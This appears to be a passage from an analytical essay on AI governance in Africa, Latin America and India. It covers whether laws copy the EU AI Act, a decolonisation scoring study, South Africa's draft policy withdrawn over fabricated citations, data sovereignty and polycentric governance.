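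Haste may explain this. African ministers called for a working group on AI in 2019, but Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the current text was largely written between April and July 2024. The African Union wanted a common position in time for United Nations talks on digital policy, and the head of its commission described the strategy as an instrument of advocacy. Outside advice also played some part. In March 2024 the OECD hosted a meeting with African Union officials and the strategy's drafters, partly to share "best practices" for the document.

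Researchers disagree about how derivative the strategy is. Yilma and Wodajo think much of its text follows Western organisations. Two articles they summarise from the same journal issue are more favourable. George Ogoh, Damien Eke and Bernd Stahl found that policies in six North African countries increasingly resembled those of Europe and North America, and contrasted them with the strategy's seemingly Africa-centred approach. Nanjala Nyabola, who draws on African feminist thought, considers the strategy's ethics a step in the right direction. These judgments are compatible if the drafters decided for themselves which values and risks mattered, such as the loss of native knowledge, but looked to Europe for ways to regulate.

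Claims of mimicry also need to be checked against the dates of the documents. *AI Ethics Shopping and Governance and Shrinking in Africa* suggests that African frameworks, including one in Mauritius, tend to follow the AI Act and may amount to mimicry. But Mauritius published its AI strategy in 2018, three years before the European Commission proposed the Act.

Most African governments have so far written AI strategies instead of laws. Yilma and Wodajo name only Morocco and Ethiopia as having begun to legislate, though Nigeria also has a bill. Ethiopia's draft follows the EU's AI Act in classifying AI systems by risk and banning some of them, but it adds criminal penalties, whereas the Act relies mainly on fines. The draft also sets out regulatory powers for the Ethiopian AI Institute, whose existing mandate includes developing and selling AI products. The EU requires national regulators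 to be independent and impartial, which is difficult for an agency that competes with the firms it regulates. The drafters appear to have copied the EU's categories without providing for the independent regulator that is supposed to apply them.

Yilma and Wodajo share Effoduh's concern about copying, but their main conclusion is that Africans will be worse protected than people elsewhere if governments stop at strategies. Effoduh wants governance based on community participation and African philosophy, particularly Ubuntu, the idea that people become persons through their relations with others. Nyabola's criticism of superficial uses of Ubuntu is relevant to this proposal, because drafters can copy the word into a preamble as easily as they can copy the EU's risk categories.

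### Scoring ten countries on decolonisation

One study has tried to measure how far African governments have decolonised their AI governance. Ayana, Dese and colleagues (2024), in *Decolonizing global AI governance*, assessed ten countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Five belonged to the team's own research network on AI and epidemics, and the other five ranked highest among the remaining countries in a 2022 index of AI readiness. The researchers asked five questions about each:

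- Does it have an institution to guide AI governance?
- Does it have a national AI strategy?
- Is sovereignty a priority in that strategy?
- Does it have data protection regulations?
- Does it require AI tools to use local data?

They scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, averaged the five scores and rounded the average to the nearest step to assign a category. Consultants from each country helped check the information. They called only Rwanda, which averaged 0.7, "decolonization-responsive". They called Cameroon, which averaged 0.35, "decolonization-blind" and the other eight countries "decolonization-aware", meaning that a country acknowledges the issue but isn't working on it.

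The scores are inconsistent. Cameroon, Senegal, Seychelles and South Africa scored zero for having a strategy, but between 0.5 and 0.75 for making sovereignty a priority in that strategy. Changing the sovereignty scores to zero would give all four countries averages of 0.35 or less and put them in the "blind" category, which originally contained only Cameroon. Ghana's strategy is labelled "non-existent" but scores 0.75, although correcting this would not change Ghana's category.

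The more serious problem with the study by Ayana and colleagues is that none of its questions concerns copying. The ten countries did best on data protection, with an average of 0.925. According to Yilma and Wodajo, African governments modelled their data protection laws directly on European ones. They had an African alternative, the African Union's 2014 Malabo Convention, but were slow to ratify it. A country can therefore get the top score for decolonised data protection with a law copied from Europe. The scores are better evidence of which institutions a country has than of whose ideas those institutions reflect.

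### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa withdrew its first draft AI policy after the news outlet News24 found that it cited academic journals that did not exist. The policy's failure therefore had little to do with Europe. The government had published the draft for comment on 10 April 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *South Africa withdraws AI policy draft after fake academic sources discovered* (2026), it proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator, along with grants and tax breaks to encourage the use of AI.

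Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government's news service, reports that he thought the "most plausible explanation" was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He said at least six of the 67 papers were suspect. A month later, TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) quoted him admitting "a non-disclosure around the use of AI in the formulation of the policy". Officials therefore used AI while preparing the policy, but the fabrications the department confirmed were in the reference list, and they do not show that AI wrote the proposals.

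The department suspended two officials. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi promised a new draft by March 2027. *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (TechCentral, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament they had no mandate to brief them. Meanwhile, the parliamentary committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

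The affair shows that writing a policy at home does not guarantee competent drafting or public participation. The department proposed three new bodies that would need staff, but had failed to check a reference list. The affair provides little evidence about whether South Africa copied foreign priorities.

### Bills in four Latin American countries

Latin American legislators have gone further than African ones in drafting AI laws. In *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, Smart (2025) searched the databases of national legislatures for bills on AI up to 21 January 2025 and added one Brazilian law from April 2025. Together, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru had produced 53 bills and laws. Smart compared their wording, the rights they offered and their treatment of environmental harm, and found both borrowed and local elements in each country's texts.

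| Country | Bills and laws | Example of a borrowed element | Example of a local element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 14 | General principles from the AI Act and UNESCO | Changes to consumer law that make businesses disclose their use of AI |
| Brazil | 14 | Classification of AI systems by risk | Energy audits for AI data centres |
| Chile | 8 | Classification of AI systems by risk | Use of AI to read mammograms where radiologists are scarce |
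| Peru | 17 | Bans on "unacceptable" uses such as social scoring | AI video surveillance across the country |

Peru is the clearest case of copying. One bill takes its risk-based approach and its bans from the AI Act. It would also require anyone who processes personal data with AI to inform the people concerned and give them an explanation and a contact, but Smart finds no binding means of enforcing this. Smart and his colleague Victor Montori describe the Peruvian pattern as "quantity without depth". The Igarapé Institute counts Peru's 2023 AI law among the world's three comprehensive ones, but Smart finds that the act itself mentions human rights without providing safeguards for them.

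Brazil's main AI bill began with an extensive list of rights, including rights to know when AI is in use, to receive an explanation and to contest a decision. The Senate weakened several of these or turned them into general duties for companies, gave more weight to risk categories, and sent the revised bill to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. The changes arguably moved the bill closer to the European model, but Brazilian senators made them, and Smart connects them with a worldwide trend towards deregulation.

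Chile's government introduced a risk-based bill in May 2024, and congress had not passed it by mid-2025. The bill counts systems that could harm the environment as high-risk, and it directs developers to consider long-term effects on democracy and nature. Smart considers the bill one of the region's better adaptations of European AI law.

Smart uses "Brussels effect" as another name for regulatory mimicry, which hides the difference between copying under market pressure and copying by choice. He compares texts but doesn't trace who drafted them or which companies, donors or trade officials spoke to the drafters. His evidence establishes that Latin American legislators borrow heavily from the EU, UNESCO and the OECD, but not why they do so.

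The most distinctive Latin American bills deal with violence against women. Legislators in all four countries have proposed or passed criminal laws on AI-made sexual images or related abuse. Brazil's April 2025 law increases the penalty for psychological violence against a woman when the offender uses AI. A 2024 EU directive also requires member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes, so Smart overstates the contrast in writing that this trend is largely absent from the Global North. But the AI Act itself did not ban systems that generate such images until it was amended in 2026, so a legislature that relied only on the original Act would have missed the problem.

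Other local ideas protect people less than the European text does. One is the surveillance bill. Another is a Peruvian legislator's proposal to require every public body to use AI, with no added safeguards. The copied bill is the only one of the three that would ban anything, but a critic who rejects European rules because they are foreign would have no reason to prefer it.

### What a borrowed duty needs

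A country that copies the AI Act's high-risk rules for credit-scoring software would require the developer to test the system, keep technical documents, build in automatic logging and design the system so that a person can oversee it. For this kind of software, the developer usually checks its own compliance, and the regulator mainly steps in after a complaint or an accident.

The regulator needs staff who can understand the documents and repeat the tests. A borrower who complains about being refused a loan seldom knows what went wrong, so someone has to compare thousands of decisions to find out whether the software treats, say, market traders unfairly. The staff also need technical standards for how to test for unfairness and how much error to accept. If they adopt the European standards, they accept choices made by committees in which their country may have no vote.

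The borrower needs a court or tribunal that can make the bank disclose its reasons and reconsider. Speed matters as much as legal powers, because a judgment that arrives after three years is too late for a shop that needed the loan to buy stock.

Access to the developer may be the hardest requirement to meet. The AI Act obliges foreign developers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, and most have a strong reason to comply because they want to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people. A developer whose only customer in a small country is one bank could ignore the same demand and leave. Kenya has had difficulty even with a company that operated on its territory. Yilma and Wodajo summarise a study by Grace Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska of Worldcoin, a project that collects biometric data to identify people. The study found several breaches of Kenya's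 2019 data protection law and problems in enforcing the rules on processing and deleting data.

A legislature could adapt the duty by placing more of it on the bank. The bank would have to give reasons for each refusal, keep records and buy only from developers who supply the necessary documents. This would put the main duty on a company the state can reach, because the bank has a local office and a licence it could lose, and in most countries a financial regulator already supervises it. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (2024) recommends something similar in general terms, urging officials to use existing laws and regulatory capabilities before creating new ones. Shifting the duty would not solve the shortage of technical staff.

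### Why the two objections lead to different remedies

Decolonial critics object that copying a law also imports the priorities of the people who wrote it. A legislature that adopts the European list of high-risk uses accepts a European judgment about which dangers matter. The list includes credit scoring and hiring, but not the working conditions of people who label data. Workers in Nairobi who spend their days reading accounts of torture could still object that nobody had consulted them about their needs, even if the copied law worked perfectly.

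The wicked-problem objection to copying a law is that, if every wicked problem is essentially unique, a rule that works in Germany may fail in Ghana because the courts, banks or habits of borrowers differ. The objection applies equally to a rule from Brazil, or to one that Ghana wrote ten years earlier for different software.

The two objections call for different remedies. To meet the decolonial objection, a government has to change who decides, for example by letting data workers, borrowers and Indigenous communities help choose what the law will address before anyone drafts it. The wicked-problem objection requires changes in how the law operates, such as a trial in one region, a review date and staff who record what goes wrong. A government could meet either objection without meeting the other. A parliament could test a European rule on credit scoring for two years and find that it reduces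 wrongful refusals, yet never ask whether credit scoring was the right place to start. A national assembly of citizens could choose its own priorities and still write a law that soon fails in practice.

Broad consultation and trials of new rules can also conflict. Consultation takes time, and people who have spent two years agreeing on a law may resent a regulator who changes it after six months. But trials also need consultation, because officials who choose the measure of success alone settle part of the dispute over priorities themselves. It would be sensible to consult on the aims and measures first, then let the regulator adjust the details within them. The African Union did neither with its strategy. It had little time to consult across 55 countries, and Yilma and Wodajo find no clear path in the strategy's text to laws that could be tested.

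### The case for borrowing

Copying European law saves some work, since a ministry with two lawyers can start from definitions that larger teams have argued over for years. Copying the AI Act saves less work than it appears to, because many of its 113 articles are tied to European agencies and procedures that the borrowing country would have to replace. No court has yet ruled on how to apply the Act's high-risk rules, either. European data protection law is more worthwhile to copy because regulators and courts have interpreted it for decades.

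Market access is a weaker reason to copy the EU's AI Act than supporters of copying it suggest. A Kenyan firm that sells high-risk software in Europe must comply with the Act whether or not Kenya has copied it. A similar law at home would spare the firm a second set of rules, but it would also impose the costs of European-style compliance on firms that sell only in Kenya.

Bargaining weight is a more promising reason to copy EU law. Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, developers that sell those systems in Europe will have to prepare technical documents for them. Sending a copy to Accra or Lima would then take little extra work, whereas a unique Ghanaian or Peruvian format would give developers an excuse to refuse. If twenty countries asked for the same documents, a developer that ignored them would risk losing twenty markets instead of one. This argument supports copying the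 duty to document a system, but not the list of high-risk uses, which each country could write for itself.

There is also historical evidence that borrowed law can work. A 2003 comparison of 49 countries by Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard found that legal institutions were more effective where countries had developed their own law, adapted the law they imported or had people who already knew its basic principles. How a country received its law mattered more than which legal tradition the law came from. The study compared whole legal systems, so it supports adaptation in general but does not show which parts of an AI law to change.

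Finally, legislators may know what they are copying and want it anyway. Táíwò's argument that people can make a borrowed idea their own applies to them too. But not every parliamentary vote should count as a choice. A legislature has a stronger claim to have made one if its members compared alternatives, changed what did not suit them and remained free to amend the result. Judging by the texts alone, Chile's bill shows more signs of this than Peru's, because Chile's drafters kept the European categories and used them to protect something they cared about.

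## What the 2019 report "The Wicked Problem of AI Governance" demands

*The Wicked Problem of AI Governance* (2019) is one of the few works that combine the wicked-problem idea, at least in the title, with a critique of Northern power over AI. Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami wrote it for IT for Change, a research and campaigning organisation in Bengaluru, and the India office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democratic Party. Its argument is closer to the dependency economics from which Quijano started than to Mignolo's philosophy of knowledge.

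Gurumurthy and Chami argue that the pursuit of profit shapes AI from the start in what they call a neoliberal economic order, one built on free trade, private ownership and light regulation. They say AI makes an unfair international economy worse by driving the growth of platforms, the companies that run the digital marketplaces where others trade. In a milder foreword, two of the foundation's staff call technology "neither good nor bad" and expect the right rules to make AI a success for everyone in India. Their view would let a government concentrate on how people use AI, while the report's argument would also require it to change who owns the data and the machines.

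### A silence in four debates

Gurumurthy and Chami review discussions of AI in four fields: human rights, work, the public sphere and weapons. They find that the discussion in each field leaves out questions of economic power.

The human rights debate centres on discrimination and privacy, such as whether a company used someone's personal data without consent. It mostly leaves out the question of who gets rich from data when no individual's rights have been violated.

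The debate about AI and work focuses on how many jobs machines will take, which misses the losses of people who stay employed. A driver in Nairobi may keep his job but hand over a growing share of each fare to a foreign company whose software sets the price. The report's own job forecasts are out of date. Estimates from those years mostly measured what machines might be able to do. In 2016, for instance, the World Bank judged that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries could technically be automated, but expected low wages and slow adoption to soften the effect. All these estimates predate ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence about work today, while the question of where the income goes remains much more relevant.

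In the public sphere, people argue over false news and what platforms should delete. Even if platforms deleted false posts, they would still earn money from attention and so have a reason to promote whatever holds it.

The debate on weapons is about whether a machine may choose whom to kill. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that 128 states agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two years drafting an international instrument on such weapons. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban. But even a ban would leave a few states and their suppliers far ahead in every other military use of AI, and an economic analysis would examine that imbalance.

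"Silence" is too strong a word for public debate. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, an attack on the business of selling predictions about people's behaviour, had come out in January 2019 and sold widely. The word fits official texts better. The OECD principles, adopted that May, cover inclusive growth but not who should own data.

### Recognition and distribution

The report separates two kinds of injustice, a distinction the American philosopher Nancy Fraser popularized in the 1990s. A failure of recognition occurs when some people are overlooked or treated as lesser, as when face-analysis software works badly on darker-skinned women. A failure of distribution occurs when people have too small a share of wealth or power, even if others treat them with respect.

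Gurumurthy and Chami use farm data to show how data can harm people economically without violating their privacy. Sensors in the soil and on tractors record moisture, temperature and yields, but don't identify anyone. A company that collects these readings from thousands of farms can estimate which districts will have a poor harvest before the farmers there know how their neighbours are doing. It can use the estimates to set the price of seed or insurance, or to decide what to offer for the crop. A farmer with two hectares then bargains with a buyer who knows far more about the harvest than he does. Because nobody has insulted him or exposed his private life, he has no grounds for complaint under a law that protects only personal data.

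Correcting a failure of recognition can even make the distribution worse. Suppose the company's model is inaccurate for small farms because most of its sensors are on large ones. A rule against bias would push the company to collect more data from small farmers, and it would then know their position better when it bargains with them.

The example depends on how many buyers there are for the crop. If five buyers have the same forecasts and compete, farmers may get better prices as well as better advice on when to irrigate. If the district has only one buyer, the farmer had little bargaining power before the sensors arrived, and has even less afterwards. Competition law might therefore help him as much as a new right over data. But a competition authority would have to notice that sensor readings give a buyer market power, and the report is right that a debate about privacy and bias would not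 lead it to that conclusion.

### Data sovereignty and a binding framework

Gurumurthy and Chami's first demand is data sovereignty, which Effoduh and Mudeyi later wanted international law to recognise. Under it, a company would need permission to pool the farmers' readings and would have to accept conditions, such as sharing the forecasts.

India came close to such a rule. In 2020 a government committee whose members included a colleague of theirs from IT for Change proposed that communities should have rights over non-personal data and exercise them through trustees. But India's 2023 data protection act covers only personal data, so it excludes soil readings that identify nobody. The closest legal answer for the farmer is the EU's Data Act, which since September 2025 has given users of connected machines, including tractors, the right to access the data those machines produce and pass it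 to someone else. This helps an individual farmer change supplier, but it doesn't give a district any say over what a company learns from all the district's farms together.

Trade agreements can restrict data sovereignty. IT for Change's *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens* (2023), a submission to the United Nations that Gurumurthy wrote with Deepti Bharthur, argues that digital trade rules under negotiation at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and in smaller groups "stifle" developing countries' room to make policy. The threat at the WTO has since shrunk. The United States stopped supporting proposals for free data flows in October 2023, and the remaining negotiators left those proposals out of their E-Commerce Agreement. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that some members are also blocking the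 agreement from becoming part of the WTO's rules, but that 67 members, 40 percent of the total, have arranged to apply it among themselves. In July 2026 India asked on what institutional basis those arrangements operated.

Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) describes India's September proposal for limits on agreements among only part of the membership, and says it will be a long time before anyone knows whether India's resistance has weakened.

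Developing countries have meanwhile regained the power to tax digital imports, unless another agreement forbids it. Since 1998 WTO members had promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software, but ministers did not extend the promise at their March 2026 conference, as Giri explains in *WTO E-Commerce Moratorium*. Members took no decision on it at a later meeting of the WTO's General Council either, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. India has a reason to hesitate over such taxes because, as Gurjar (2026) points out in *WTO Digital Trade*, it was among the largest exporters of digitally delivered services in 2025 and would suffer if others taxed them. Open trade can therefore benefit a country that has little power over data, even while weakening its control further.

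Regional agreements are more restrictive. Chile, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and Vietnam belong to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that requires them to let data cross borders for business, with an exception for legitimate public policy. A government that wanted to keep farm data in the country would have to justify doing so under that exception.

Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, a 2026 essay on a digital-justice website, presents American tariffs as a greater danger. It reports that the United States raised tariffs on Brazil in 2025 over its regulation of American platforms and its public payment system, and pressed India to give up digital taxes and controls on data flows. The motives were more mixed than this suggests. The American order on Brazil also cited the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and half of the 50 percent tariff on India was a penalty for buying Russian oil.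 India did abolish its last digital tax in April 2025. A right to control data is less useful to a country that would lose its export market by exercising it.

The second demand, a binding global framework on data and AI, would give weaker states some protection against such pressure, but no such framework exists. Bot Populi notes that the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi, which more than 90 countries endorsed, still relies on "industry-led voluntary measures". A UN working group on data governance can only make recommendations. The Digital Regulation Platform, a guide for regulators, lists the Council of Europe's convention on AI among the binding instruments, but that treaty binds only states that ratify it, exempts national security and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. It also does not address who owns data. Its purpose is to protect human rights,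 democracy and the rule of law, so a government could comply fully without changing the farmer's position.

### Data pools and limits on companies

Gurumurthy and Chami also want public data pools and the capacity to build AI, under local as well as national control. The UN advisory body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) supports part of this. One of its guiding principles is to build AI governance "in step with data governance and the promotion of data commons", which are data that many people may use under shared rules.

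India has made progress on the national half. In 2024 the government approved an AI programme with a budget of about $1.25 billion. The programme rents out processors at subsidised prices and hosts public datasets. Ministries in New Delhi run it, and a village cooperative has no obvious say in which datasets it includes or who may use them.

The best-known example of local control comes from a rich country. Te Hiku Media, a Maori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered more than 300 hours of speech in ten days by asking Maori speakers to read aloud. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language and refused to give them to outside companies. People contributed because they trusted the organisation. This approach is harder to apply to soil readings, which are valuable only in large quantities and which a tractor may send to its manufacturer before the farmer sees them.

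Even under the public control that the report demands, the companies with the most computing power will get the most out of pooled data if anyone may use it. IT for Change's 2023 submission therefore proposes that users state their purpose, that permissions expire, and that private developers be required to give something back to the pool. These conditions are sensible, but a public body would have to check whether developers had met them, which is difficult once a model has been trained on the data.

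The Living Library's *Could a global wicked problems agency incentivize data sharing* summarises a contrasting plan for an international "Wicked Problems Agency" that would encourage companies, governments and citizens to share data and analyse it together. That might work well for predicting epidemics, where useful patterns cross borders, but for farm prices it would move decisions about data access even further from the farmers affected.

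Capacity remains the weakest part. Bot Populi reports that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data centre capacity and that in some countries a single graphics processor costs 60 to 75 percent of yearly output per person. That price must refer to a modest chip, because the chips developers use for leading models cost many times the yearly output per person in most of Africa. A district pool could still run small models on cheap machines, which may be enough for crop advice.

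The report's last demand is to limit transnational firms through patent terms, investment controls and audits. WTO law requires members to protect patents for at least 20 years from filing, so India could not lawfully shorten the term for AI patents on its own. The least developed countries are exempt until 2034. Shorter patents might achieve little, because the companies with the strongest models protect them mainly by keeping the details secret and owning the computers they depend on.

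Governments do use investment controls, though rarely for the reason Gurumurthy and Chami had in mind. In April 2020 India began to require approval for investment from countries on its land borders, a measure aimed mainly at China. The same month Facebook announced it was buying a tenth of Jio Platforms, India's largest mobile operator, for $5.7 billion, and the Indian authorities let the deal through. Many poorer countries, meanwhile, want more foreign investment. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) observes that the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states criticizes deals among part of the WTO's membership, yet two-thirds of the group's members have joined one that makes investing easier. That agreement covers procedures such as permits and does not abolish screening.

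The EU has gone furthest on audits, with a law that makes the largest online platforms pay for an independent audit every year. The Pacific pact again hinders its members, because it forbids them to demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale. An auditor can still learn a good deal without the code by running test cases through a system and examining the results.

A treaty on business and human rights could support all these limits by holding companies accountable for harm abroad. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Binding treaty* traces the proposal to a 2014 resolution that Ecuador and South Africa drafted at the UN Human Rights Council. Five drafts appeared between 2018 and 2023, but there is still no treaty. The twelfth round of talks opened in Geneva on 12 October 2026. That day, *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026), a statement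 from the Austrian human rights group Südwind, called on Austria's government to end its silence and take an active part.

Campaigners disagree about how close the UN Binding Treaty is to completion. Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears* described a strong treaty as "on the horizon" after twelve years. CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development organisations, found that negotiators had still not adequately addressed victims' access to justice or responsibility along the whole supply chain, and asked them to put substance before speed. Huruy (2026), in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, reports that the idea of an international court for transnational companies had also been raised in the talks.

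Both of CIDSE's concerns matter for AI. A content moderator in Nairobi typically works for a local contractor, while the company that needs the work is in California. Kenya's Court of Appeal decided in 2024 that moderators could sue Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya. National courts can therefore already hear some claims against foreign companies, but each group of workers has to establish jurisdiction again, and then collect any damages even if the company has few assets in the country.

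### Whether sovereignty protects people from their own state

A government that controls farm data can help farmers bargain with buyers. It can also use the data to cut subsidies to prospering villages or monitor villages that protest. This danger is real in India, where the report comes from. During the 2021 farmers' protests, the Indian government ordered Twitter to block more than a thousand accounts.

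Governments usually mean their own authority when they speak of sovereignty. The Group of 77 put sovereignty beside "non-interference in their internal affairs" in its *Ministerial Declaration* (2026). The group also complained there that inequitable trading and technological systems persist, which is close to Gurumurthy and Chami's diagnosis. A government can sincerely hold both positions and still use sovereignty to deflect questions about how it treats its citizens. Appeals to sovereignty can also obstruct international rules. According to Bot Populi, China cited sovereignty in 2024 when it declined to join a non-binding pact against letting AI control nuclear weapons.

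The report calls for subsidiarity and the separation of powers. Subsidiarity means leaving each decision to the smallest body able to make it, so a village or district would control its soil data and a ministry would have to ask for it. Separation of powers means that the officials who want the data do not also decide whether they may have it.

Subsidiarity helps protect communities against a distant ministry, but the largest landowner may control the local body and use information about his neighbours' harvests for his own benefit. Subsidiarity also needs legal force, though a village that depends on the ministry for its roads and budget will find it hard to refuse a request for data even when it has the legal right to do so.

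India's record on separating powers is discouraging. Its 2023 data protection act lets the central government exempt any state agency on grounds such as security or public order, and the same government appoints the board that enforces the act. Kenya offers a better example, in which a court checked the state without giving any foreign company more power. After the Nubian Rights Forum and others challenged the national identity system, the High Court ruled in January 2020 that the state could not collect DNA or satellite coordinates of people's homes, and that the system needed a proper legal framework before going ahead.

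The report's answer therefore depends on courts that are already independent, so it works least well where citizens most need it. This is a serious limit, but not a reason to leave the data with foreign companies. Those companies also hand over records when a government orders them to, and a state can buy surveillance tools without owning any data pools. The answer lacks a right that holds against the state as well as the company. Most of the objection would be met if a farmers' cooperative could refuse both, and go to court when either ignored its refusal. IT for Change moved in this direction in 2023 by proposing independent national bodies in which citizens would judge whether a use of AI was necessary at all. "Sovereignty" would then be a misleading name for the approach, because states use the word to claim the control that such a right would divide.

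### A definite cause and a "wicked" problem

"The Wicked Problem of AI Governance" never defines "wicked", and its closing remarks apply the word to development. It also gives a clear diagnosis, that an economy organised for profit turns AI against the South. Rittel and Webber held that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, so Gurumurthy and Chami's diagnosis can be definitive only if the problem isn't wicked in that sense. If the problem is wicked, their diagnosis is one formulation among several, and they need to give readers a reason to prefer it.

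One could argue that the injustice is clear and only the remedy is wicked. The farm example supports this, because people who agree that the small farmer is falling behind may still disagree about whether to open the data to everyone, give it to a cooperative, tax the company or break it up. Each choice would leave some people worse off, and they might include small farmers. Rittel and Webber would not accept separating the problem from its solution in this way, but Alford and Head's grid allows it.

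"The injustice is clear" covers both the harm and its cause, but it may be clear that the farmer is worse off than he ought to be and unclear why. The cause could be the company's pursuit of profit, but also a lack of rival buyers, expensive credit or a plot too small to live on. A state-owned buyer with the same forecasts could drive prices down just as hard to keep food cheap in the cities. The profit motive, the report's definite cause, explains part of the harm, but the objection about state power shows that removing it would not be enough.

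On another reading, the dispute is about who may formulate the problem. Rittel and Webber wrote that an analyst's world view usually decides which explanation wins, and the report adds that some analysts have far more money and access than others. This fits the complaint about silence very well. On this reading, Gurumurthy and Chami need only claim that Southern farmers and workers should have a say before officials fix the agenda. But the report makes the stronger claim that current analysis misses the point, which is a claim about what is true. Their own authority to formulate the problem is also open to question, because nobody elected a research organisation in Bengaluru to speak for farmers, and a farmer might be more worried about the price of diesel than about AI.

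The remaining option is to drop the word "wicked" because it hides who is responsible. The best argument for this comes from a 2023 submission by IT for Change, the report writers' own organisation. In it, IT for Change attacks the "myth of 'ungovernability'", the idea that AI is so new and unknowable that ordinary principles no longer apply. It cites competition and consumer law as precedents and argues that the duty of care should rest on the most powerful party in the chain. The submission doesn't mention wicked problems, but its criticism applies to them too. A company accused of underpaying moderators could use the claim that the problem has no definitive formulation and no final solution as an excuse, even though it could raise their pay immediately.

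The report could drop the word "wicked" from its title, since no step of its argument depends on it. The idea that remedies create new losers is worth keeping, but it can be stated in ordinary words. It applies to some of the four demands more than others. A law that lets moderators sue the company they ultimately work for is a fairly clear answer to a clear wrong. Deciding who should control a district's soil data is much closer to what Rittel and Webber described, because the farmers, the landowner, the ministry and the buyer all have a claim to be heard, and each would describe the problem differently.

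## The case for several overlapping institutions

When farmers, a landowner, a ministry and a buyer each describe the soil data problem differently, a single agency that has to settle it will end up choosing one of the descriptions. Policy scholars who consider AI regulation a wicked problem therefore favour polycentric governance, in which several overlapping and partly independent bodies make the rules.

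### From a wicked problem to several institutions

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can state a wicked problem neutrally, so a body that acts alone imposes one statement of it.
2. Nobody can fully test a solution in advance, so some errors appear only in use.
3. Bodies with different duties, which answer to different people, notice different errors.
4. If these bodies can see one another's results and have the power to act, they will correct errors that a single body would miss.
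5. Several bodies that see the problem differently should therefore act on it and watch each other.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) offers some support for the first premise. It compares manifesto-style texts about AI and finds that each vision of the future contains its own assumptions about risk, which could narrow a government's choice of policies if it adopted that vision. Manifestos are more one-sided than most regulators, so the study is better evidence of how framing works than of how often it misleads a government.

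The first two premises show only that a single body will make mistakes, but several bodies could all make the same ones. If three regulators copy the EU's list of high-risk uses, all three will probably overlook the working conditions of people who label data. A single agency can also build disagreement into its own structure, for example with a complaints office independent of the staff who approve products. The case for several institutions therefore rests on the third and fourth premises, which hold only if the bodies differ in outlook and exchange what they find.

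Two of the ten properties of wicked problems are that every attempt at a solution is a one-shot operation and that every problem is essentially unique. If both held fully, the institutions could not learn from each other. Ghana, for example, could learn nothing from a rule that failed in Kenya. But credit-scoring cases are probably similar enough for lessons from one country to apply in another.

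### Polycentric governance

The idea of polycentric governance dates from 1961, when Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren defended American metropolitan areas against the charge that their many small governments were chaotic. The three argued that formally independent governments can still work as a system if they take each other into account, sign contracts with each other or have some central way to resolve conflicts. Whether the governments in a particular place do so is an empirical question.

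In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, and her colleagues compared police departments in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and other American cities. They found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But metropolitan areas did better with only a few crime laboratories and radio services. The best scale depended on the task, which suggests that countries could handle complaints about AI separately while sharing an expensive testing laboratory.

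Ostrom also studied communities that manage fisheries, forests and irrigation canals without either selling them or handing them to the state. She looked for specific rules that the successful communities had in common and found none, because the rules varied too much from place to place. She did find eight more general features:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to what they gain.
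- Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start low and rise for repeated violations.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- In larger systems, small bodies work within larger ones.

A later review covered more than 100 studies, and about two-thirds of them confirmed that lasting arrangements had most of these features and failed ones did not. This evidence is good for canals and forests but weaker for AI, because farmers who share a canal meet often and all suffer if it silts up, whereas a foreign lender may lose nothing when its software wrongly refuses a borrower.

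*A Polycentric Approach for Addressing Wicked Social Problems* (2025), a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, explicitly connects Ostrom's work to wicked problems. It identifies four benefits of having many decision-making centres. They can try different policies at the same time and learn from each other's results. Competition gives them a reason to serve people well. Duplication that looks wasteful serves as a reserve, so a failure in one place does not bring down the whole system. And good results can emerge from many local actions without a central plan.

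The benefit of competition among governments does not carry over well to AI. The paper's example is citizens who move to places with better policies, although it concedes that moving is expensive and many people cannot do it. A market trader in Lusaka will not move to Nairobi for a fairer credit score, but a lender can easily move its registration. Governments may therefore compete to please the lender. They are also less certain to learn from each other than the paper suggests. The paper accepts that feedback on wicked problems is often slow or misleading, so they may copy a policy that only appears to work.

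The paper supports its case with short accounts of disaster recovery and climate policy, which illustrate the theory but do not compare it with a centralised alternative. It also treats most social problems as wicked and describes American schooling as polycentric, with teachers who know their pupils and a federal department that has money and experts. By the paper's own account, then, the argument for several AI institutions applies equally to schools.

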